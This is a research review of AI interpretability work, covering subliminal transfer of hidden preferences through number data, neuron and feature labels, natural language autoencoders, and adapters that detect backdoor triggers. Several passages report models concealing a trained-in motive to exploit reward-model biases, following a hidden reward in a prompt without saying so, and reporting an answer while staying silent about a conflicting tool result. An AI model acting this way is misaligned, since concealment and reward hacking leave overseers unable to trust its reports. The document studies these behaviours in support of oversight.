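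To test this, they trained a network on images altered toward random classes, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that it would learn mostly invisible patterns. They then rebuilt the test images to keep only the robust patterns, which people find much easier to interpret. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, the network should have done no better than guessing. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%. With the fixed rule, which rules out leaks of visible information, the scores were 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The evidence for a link is therefore fairly good for ImageNet but weak for CIFAR-10. The network trained with random classes also scored 47% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, well above its score on the rebuilt ones, so much of what it learned may have no visible counterpart.

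People can sometimes guess how a network will label an image, even when the label is absurd. Buckner describes a 2019 experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label well above chance. But these were mainly nonsense images that networks confidently label as objects, and people can see the shapes and textures in them. The result suggests that people can partly understand some of the strangest-looking errors, but it does not extend to the panda image, because people cannot see what was changed in it.

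These objections weaken the argument for alien concepts but do not refute it. Image classifiers do use patterns that people cannot recognize, at least when they learn from labels, and an attacker can exploit these patterns. It is much less clear whether the patterns should be called concepts. It is also uncertain how often they cause mistakes when nobody is attacking. The relabeling experiment measured how much they contribute to *correct* answers on ordinary photographs, but it did not estimate how many mistakes they cause on such photographs.

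Engineers can make a network rely less on these patterns through *adversarial training*, in which they add newly altered images with the correct labels throughout training. Crawford and colleagues found that this raised accuracy under the 8-step attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

### A preference hidden in numbers

People miss some patterns in images partly because of the limits of human eyesight, but they can also miss patterns in text even when they can read every character. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which one language model picks up another's preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference.

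The design, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, has four steps:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue thousands of sequences of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They take a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, and train it further on the teacher's numbers.
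4. They ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for owls was asked to continue the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and wrote 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A reader would find no sign of owls in those numbers. Yet in one of the paper's experiments with cats, a student model trained on data of this kind named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time.

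Researchers have partly located the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier findings. Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of the word "owl" in a model also raises the probability of certain numbers, such as 087. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends mostly on rare positions in the sequences where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. The second finding can be stated in plain English, but someone who has only the numbers cannot apply it, because finding those positions requires running the models.

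Other models are usually no better at detecting the signal than people are. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no effect between different models, although Feng and colleagues have since observed weak transfer. So a verifier built on an unrelated model might detect nothing wrong with the numbers.

A related effect, *phantom transfer*, turned out to be less mysterious. The teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing sequences, and a filter is meant to remove every answer that hints at the preference. The filtered data can still influence unrelated models. Feng and colleagues recount that later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers. People and language models could often identify these traces by reading the answers, but nobody had read them closely enough before.

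### Whether the effect depends on one training method

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a side effect of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way of training a model further. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights W₀, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r sets how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights directly.

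The effect also depended on how the conversation opened. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without that instruction. A tester who used a different opening could easily have missed the preference.

Feng and colleagues showed that the main conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks and steadily less as rank rose. Training all the weights produced only 3% "cat" answers with 25,800 number sequences, but it transferred the preference strongly with 500,000. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026),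 in *Subliminal Steering*, likewise found LoRA unnecessary when they built the preference into the teacher's activations instead of its instructions.

LoRA therefore makes the effect appear with much less data, but does not create it. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student model with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorize the sequences, but that with more examples or fewer adjustable weights, it is simpler to imitate the model that produced them, including its preference for cats. The same file of numbers can be almost harmless in one training run and change the model's behavior in another, so inspecting the file alone cannot show whether it is safe.

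### Describing the process and naming the preference

People can describe much of how the preference gets from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces it to a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to the model's activations. The instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one such vector, and it shifts everything the teacher writes, including the digits it chooses. A student that learns to imitate those digits ends up with a similar vector, which also affects what it says about animals.

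To test this account, they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect. When they added the student's vector to an untrained model, it began to favor the animal. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not pick up the preference from numbers either.

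The account also explains why the effect depends on the models being related, since different models represent the same idea with different vectors. A vector from Qwen, which wrote one set of numbers, made those numbers easier to predict, while the corresponding vector from another model, OLMo, made predictions worse. Blank and colleagues believed that the effect needed an adaptive optimizer, a training procedure that scales the updates to each weight separately, but Feng and colleagues obtained it without one by using more data.

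It is even possible to recover the preference from the numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that, on average, no instruction makes the teacher's numbers more probable than the instruction that the teacher actually had. They therefore look for the instruction s that minimizes

mean of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is the start of a sequence, y is the teacher's continuation, and p is the probability that the original model gives to y. Their method first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of an instruction. It then asks the same model to put that list into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

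In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. One text began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". A similar earlier method succeeded in 17 runs, and seven other methods never did. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions, and it suggested "a strict numeric puzzle solver". Some of the others found gibberish strings that helped the model predict the numbers, so a text can contain information that a model can use but a reader cannot.

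The numbers are therefore a borderline case. The description "numbers that this model writes when someone tells it to love cats" is short, true and easy to understand, and the model can apply it by comparing the numbers' probabilities with and without the instruction. But people cannot sort the numbers at all, so the model's classifications do not substitute for human ones.

Amjith and colleagues read the preference from the student's weights instead. They measured how strongly the changes from training pointed toward each of 12,688 English words. The right word ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten". The method ranks some word first even for a student with no hidden preference, so they also compared the scores with those of students trained on neutral numbers. The scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

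Knowing what a preference is about does not tell us whether it is love or hate. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. For cats, at least, the students picked up mostly the topic, so it would be false to say that they inherited their teacher's feelings.

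## Descriptions drawn from a model's internal states

Amjith and colleagues could read a student model's interest in cats from its weights, although people could see nothing about cats in its training data. Looking inside a model may therefore support descriptions that its inputs and outputs do not. Kempf and colleagues suggested this too, after comparing answers failed to reveal that a Gemma model assumed its users were women. But descriptions of a model's internals are harder to check, because nobody has a set of correct interpretations to compare them with. If the description is that a detector misses signs in snow, an engineer can count the misses.

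### Labels for single neurons and features

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short label for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how active the neuron would be on ten pieces of text, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity.

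Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from the top 0.6% by this score. On average, 64% of the texts matching a label activated its neuron (*precision*), and 50% of the texts activating a neuron matched its label (*recall*). Precision corresponds to failure rate and recall to coverage, with an active neuron in place of an error. One neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

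Among these 300 labels, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate label. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but five random texts will rarely include "2001", so the error will probably not lower the score.

A label can accurately describe a neuron that has no effect on the model's answers. To test this, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activity of the neurons labeled as responding to years with their activity on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the concept had much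 larger effects, so the model stored the information in its neurons, but the labels were poor at identifying which ones.

Some labels were also ambiguous. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark, and more than 30% of the labels contained the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for such explanations.

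GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old, and most researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, but the problems remain. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to control the output of a Llama 3.1 model by turning labeled features up or down. This worked in some cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

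Language models still write most of the labels and grade them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find out why a label is bad. Sometimes a feature responds to texts that have nothing in common, so no label would be right. In other cases the texts share a topic, tone or spelling pattern that the label misses, so a better label exists. A low score alone doesn't show which is the case. Similarly, an engineer who can't find a description of a detector's errors can't tell from that alone whether one exists.

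Cammarata argues that researchers have often given up on neurons that did have a good description. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Shone and Dunlap's November study for Anthropic similarly found that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

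Other researchers are less optimistic. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a coauthor of the 2023 test, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that for the best models the share of the internal computation that anyone understands is below 0.01%. Both sides could be largely right, because knowing what each neuron responds to would not reveal how large groups of them together produce an error.

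### Turning an activation into text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs instead of labeling its parts one by one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and explains it in writing. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have contained much of the original's information.

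Training minimizes the average rebuilding error:

L = mean of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and R(V(h)) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from that text. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. At a score of 0.7, the text has removed 70% of the squared error that guessing the average would leave.

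Training proceeds as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses when it receives the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to go from the guesses to the activations. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
3. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from them.
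4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its error. The verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, becomes more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small errors.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 many times.

The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Steps 3 to 5 don't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In some early experiments without Claude's guesses, the explanations became gibberish while the rebuilding improved.

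The two models might therefore have developed a private code, in which the choice or order of words carried information that a human reader would miss. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points, or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should disrupt a code that relied on particular English words or their order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information was in the sentences' meaning.

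Many of those sentences were still false. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 with the passages Opus had been reading. About 64% of the claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% of the claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of the claims about specific details. When a passage was about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

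The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across the explanations of nearby words, since recurring claims are more often true. They also tried deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. These checks cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can compare with the text, and there is no similar reference for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

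### Leads that the outputs did not provide

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the cause was not obvious from the replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on five such conversations and found that its explanations kept mentioning the language of the coming reply long before the model switched to it. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the explanations even before the user mentioned vodka, which might otherwise have looked like the trigger. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

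The model seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker on very little evidence. The researchers suspected that the training data was faulty, perhaps because someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. The explanations gave them a lead that would have been hard to get from the replies alone, but the strongest evidence came from the training data, which anyone with access could check. A few successful cases don't show how often such leads are wrong.

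A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers trained it on documents about a made-up study that listed 52 supposed biases in the programs that grade models' answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd behavior. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

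However, the explanations did not help the agents find significantly more of the odd behaviors. They mainly helped an agent that had already noticed an odd behavior, such as the chocolate, connect it with the grading programs, so they were more useful for finding the cause than for listing the behaviors. The explanations also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, since those agents mostly searched data from the later stages of training and not the earlier data that contained the made-up study. Agents that could search only the earlier data gained nothing, because a simple search often led them to the study.

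The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers in an AI safety training program tested how much the final explanations depend on Claude's opening guesses. They used the published code to train natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only Claude's instructions.

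Some changes had little effect. In one experiment, every guess ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer copied this sentence at first but dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. Claude accordingly described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art as a text about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one system on these false guesses and another on normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the statements in both systems' explanations of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for statements that were partly true:

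| Claude's opening guesses | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Statements true of the text before | Statements true of the text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were untrue. Text can therefore carry the information in an activation without describing it truthfully. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cats" for every passage about dogs and vice versa. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swap and rebuild the activations accurately, but people reading the explanations would be wrong every time.

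Such a system would probably also pass the paraphrasing and translation tests for private codes. A false description such as "this passage is about cats" is still false when translated into French, and the reconstructor can still undo the swap. These tests can show that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the sentences, but not that the sentences are true.

However, the false statements may not have carried much of the information. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the trained system did the same in the researchers' example. When the researchers trained a third system on only the part of Claude's guesses that concerned the end of the passage, it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true details might therefore account for most of the score, in which case a high FVE would be no reason to believe the rest of the explanation.

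The normal system's results are also worrying, since reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction but reduced the share of true statements from 21% to 7.6%. These figures may not apply to larger models. The researchers studied one small, fairly old model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's team had used for it. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 made far more true statements even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. In practice, nobody would start from false guesses. But the experiment shows that training does little to correct bad guesses, so the accuracy of the explanations depends largely on the quality of the initial guesses.

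This does not undermine the discovery about the Russian replies, which rests on the faulty training examples rather than the FVE. It does mean researchers need such outside evidence each time.

### Models that report how training changed them

Researchers can make a known change to a model, ask what changed, and check the answer against the change they made. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* with 4,760 altered versions of the same model. Each version answered normally unless the user's message began with a secret trigger, a "SEP code" that started with three particular digits. The trigger made it bring up its own hidden topic, such as the NBA.

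The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any of the versions, so that the combined model would name its own topic. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, minimizes

mean of −log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ is the i-th altered model, A is the adapter, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", yᵢ is the correct topic, and P is the probability that the combined model gives to that answer. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the remaining 100. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

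| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the altered model directly | 1.21 |
| Have another model guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Add the adapter and ask | 4.76 |

Ordinary questions worked about as well as the adapter only when the questioner already knew the trigger and put it before each question. The adapter also scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, a kind of trigger absent from its training. In this case, access to the weights revealed what a tester who read only the model's answers would almost certainly have missed.

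But the adapter revealed only the behavior, not the inputs that cause it. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the three digits of the trigger, but the adapters got none right in 100 tests on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. They compare the problem to a computer program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so can be extremely hard. If models store the conditions for some failures in this way, an overseer could learn what a model might do wrong without getting a description of when it would do it.

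The adapters were also narrow. One trained to report hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarizing the news story that another set of altered models had learned, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. An engineer would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to look for. Goel and colleagues think more varied training examples might help.

### How much behavior a self-description preserves

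Models readily describe themselves without any special training. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examines whether such a description contains enough to reproduce the model's behavior. The name comes from the quine, a program that prints its own code. The researchers measured how ten models from nine laboratories chose between two options on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a rounded figure or the exact one. Each model then wrote a description of itself. The researchers put this description in a second model's instructions and checked whether the second model's choices became more like the first's.

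Because the models sometimes answer differently on a second try, the score compares probabilities:

fidelity = 1 − mean of JSD(author's probabilities, receiver's probabilities)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) for a question is 0 if the two models choose each option at the same rate as each other, and 1 if they always choose opposite options. If the author always picks the first option and the receiver picks it half the time, that question gets a fidelity (1 − JSD) of about 0.69. A second run of the same model scored 0.979 on average, and unrelated models scored about 0.89 without reading any description.

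| Text in the receiving model's instructions | Average change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| The author's description of itself, about 500 words | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose of the same length | −0.010 |
| A list of the author's answers to the same questions | +0.097 |
| Written rules that had set the author's preferences | +0.198 |
| The author's description of itself while following those rules | +0.185 |

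The sizes of the gains are not directly comparable, because the models that followed written rules started out much less like the receivers, but the effects clearly differ in direction. Ordinary self-descriptions, whether 100 or 2,000 words long, did not make other models behave more like the author on average. The receivers changed their choices, but mostly in directions unrelated to the author's preferences. The same receivers could follow a self-description when the author's preferences came from written rules, so they were able to use this kind of text.

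Models could therefore pass on preferences that someone had given them in words, but not those they had acquired in training. Babu and colleagues note that the comparison does not show why, since a model that follows written rules can more or less repeat them. The ordinary self-descriptions could still be true, since a person can truthfully say "I value precision" without telling anyone how to answer 110 specific questions. Even the model that wrote the description matched its own earlier choices less closely after reading it, with fidelity falling from 0.979 to 0.918.

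The test measured preferences, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent for errors. It would mean asking a model to describe where it fails, giving the description to a second model, and checking whether the second model could predict the first one's mistakes on new questions. This would be easier than the preference test in one respect, because the second model would only have to predict the mistakes, not make them.

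Self-descriptions may be incomplete because models can report on only part of what happens inside them. A July 2026 paper summarized in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar concern about verbalizers, which is that a model with a secret trigger might be unable to put it into words even if other methods can detect it. This would fit the adapters' failure to name the three digits.

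### Familiar motives for unfamiliar processes

All these methods rely on language models that learned to write from human text. Because human writing is full of motives, such a model may describe an unfamiliar process as a familiar motive. In the first step of training a natural language autoencoder, Claude is even told to say what the model is "thinking about". The FVE can't correct this, because if an activation always leads the verbalizer to write "the model is suspicious", the reconstructor can use the phrase whether or not anything like suspicion is present.

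In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An analysis of the model's features suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that its own result influenced the answer more than the tool's did. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, but not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A reader could infer such a plan from the explanations alone, because they referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer.

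The question also affects the finding that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports that explanations of Claude's internal states showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But one phrase counted as a sign was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model could recognize the format of a well-known benchmark without suspecting a test.

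Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, and the signs of awareness became less common or stayed the same in every test. This could happen because the model suspected a test less often, or because it merely recognized the format less often. Telling these explanations apart would require a case where they predict different behavior, such as a test that looks artificial but resembles no known benchmark.

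One of their experiments supports a description that sounds like a motive. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation of an activation from the end of that line and edited it to describe a penalty instead of a reward. They had the reconstructor turn both versions of the text into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. "The model represents even numbers as rewarded" therefore describes something that influences its choice, at least in this artificial setting. The behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

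*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives a reason to keep describing models in terms of something like goals and beliefs. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, they still do not know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it has the first as a goal or only believes that someone else does. Only a description of this kind makes these distinctions, which matter a great deal for safety. But Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that may fit AI systems badly, and expects that researchers may have to refine them or develop new categories.

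## New words for concepts people lack

If everyday words fit AI systems badly, as Chalmers suspects, people could invent better ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we will have to. On this view, some failures that nobody can describe today lack only a name, like the mottled light in the stop-sign example.

### The argument and its premises

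The argument has three steps:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Some machine concepts have no human equivalent, and others only resemble the human concepts people match them with.
2. Existing words therefore misdescribe machine concepts, and tempt researchers to see familiar ideas in a model.
3. New words can avoid this if they are specific enough to be informative, general enough to reuse, and stand for something that people are able to learn.

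In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific, and "thing" is too general.

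The first premise is plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Some people expect the remaining differences to disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities will increase them, since people do not know how to do what those systems do. But a program can also beat people by calculating further ahead, which requires no concept that people lack.

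The second premise matters less for describing failure modes than for understanding how a model works, because the word "snow" can predict a detector's errors even if it doesn't match the detector's concept.

The most direct objection to the third premise is that a long phrase in existing words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a phrase may exist for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". This is a good case for new words, but a weaker one than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that they are convenient rather than necessary.

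Some evidence suggests that using a phrase in place of a new word loses information as well as brevity. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a *soft prompt*, a series of embeddings that takes the place of words in a model's input. They used it to make one model imitate another that had received extra training in mathematics. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' predictions, mainly by making the first model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%. The phrase "it checks its intermediate results" therefore described the main change accurately, but reproduced almost none of the effect when given as an instruction. An overseer who only has to predict a model's behavior may need much less detail than a model that has to copy it.

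Better phrases might also close more of the gap. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into English. When used as instructions, the translations kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. One soft prompt sorted sentences by whether they were about drums, pianos, violins, flutes or guitars. Its translation named all five instruments but added harps, cellos and banjos.

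### Training a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach a model a new word. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding before processing it. The method adds one embedding for an invented word and changes nothing else:

1. The researchers copy the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
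2. They add a request containing the invented word to ordinary questions, for example "Give me a ~w answer".
3. They pair each question with an answer that has the property they want, such as being one sentence long, and with one of the model's usual answers.
4. They adjust the new embedding until the model favors the first kind of answer.

In its simplest form, training looks for the embedding e that minimizes

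mean of −log p(y | x, e)

where x is a question with the request added, y is an answer with the desired property, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The main experiments used a version that also makes the usual answers less likely by comparison. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

The researchers trained words for seven properties in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 700 questions per word. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of answers it referred to, and had a larger model combine the replies into one instruction. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the invented word and measuring whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. In the table, 0% means no change from Gemma's usual answers and 100%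 means a change as large as in the training examples.

| Property of the answers | Invented word | Gemma's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
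| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations worked surprisingly well, given that Gemma had seen only examples of the properties, not descriptions. But an explanation can score well without being accurate. The explanation for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but the researchers had created the training examples by asking for answers with factual errors or other serious flaws. Plug-in evaluation can't detect this difference if it measures only how wrong the answers are.

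Some explanations of a new word also reflected the existing word it was first copied from. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These synonyms had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like".

A model may also use trained embeddings well but explain them badly. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers asked a model about soft prompts, which are trained embeddings, for arithmetic. When they asked about the embeddings in isolation, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question included the context used in training, the model often described the task correctly. But with one soft prompt, it got 96% of one-digit additions right and still usually described the task as continuing a sequence.

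An invented word can stand for more than a single concept. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes research in which one trained embedding made an unchanged model reproduce an entire text, so a new word could abbreviate a long set of instructions.

All seven properties in the table already had names in English, so the experiment mostly taught human concepts to a machine. To learn about failures, people need words that teach them the machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues tried to make one in their earlier paper. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word, "good-M", on the answers it scored highest. Asking for "extremely good-M" answers produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for "extremely not good-M" answers produced 3.2. For a tiramisu recipe, the first request produced an effusive answer and the second a refusal. The word helped generate examples, but people then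 described those examples with words they already had.

Another invented word, from the later paper, was used to request answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. A person can use the word to control Gemma without understanding how Gemma interprets it, since they would probably struggle to recognize such answers by reading them.

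### A synonym for machines only

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which was nonsense, and its list included "lack".

The researchers tested the synonym "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the length of the training examples. Its instructions for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught Gemini the invented word.

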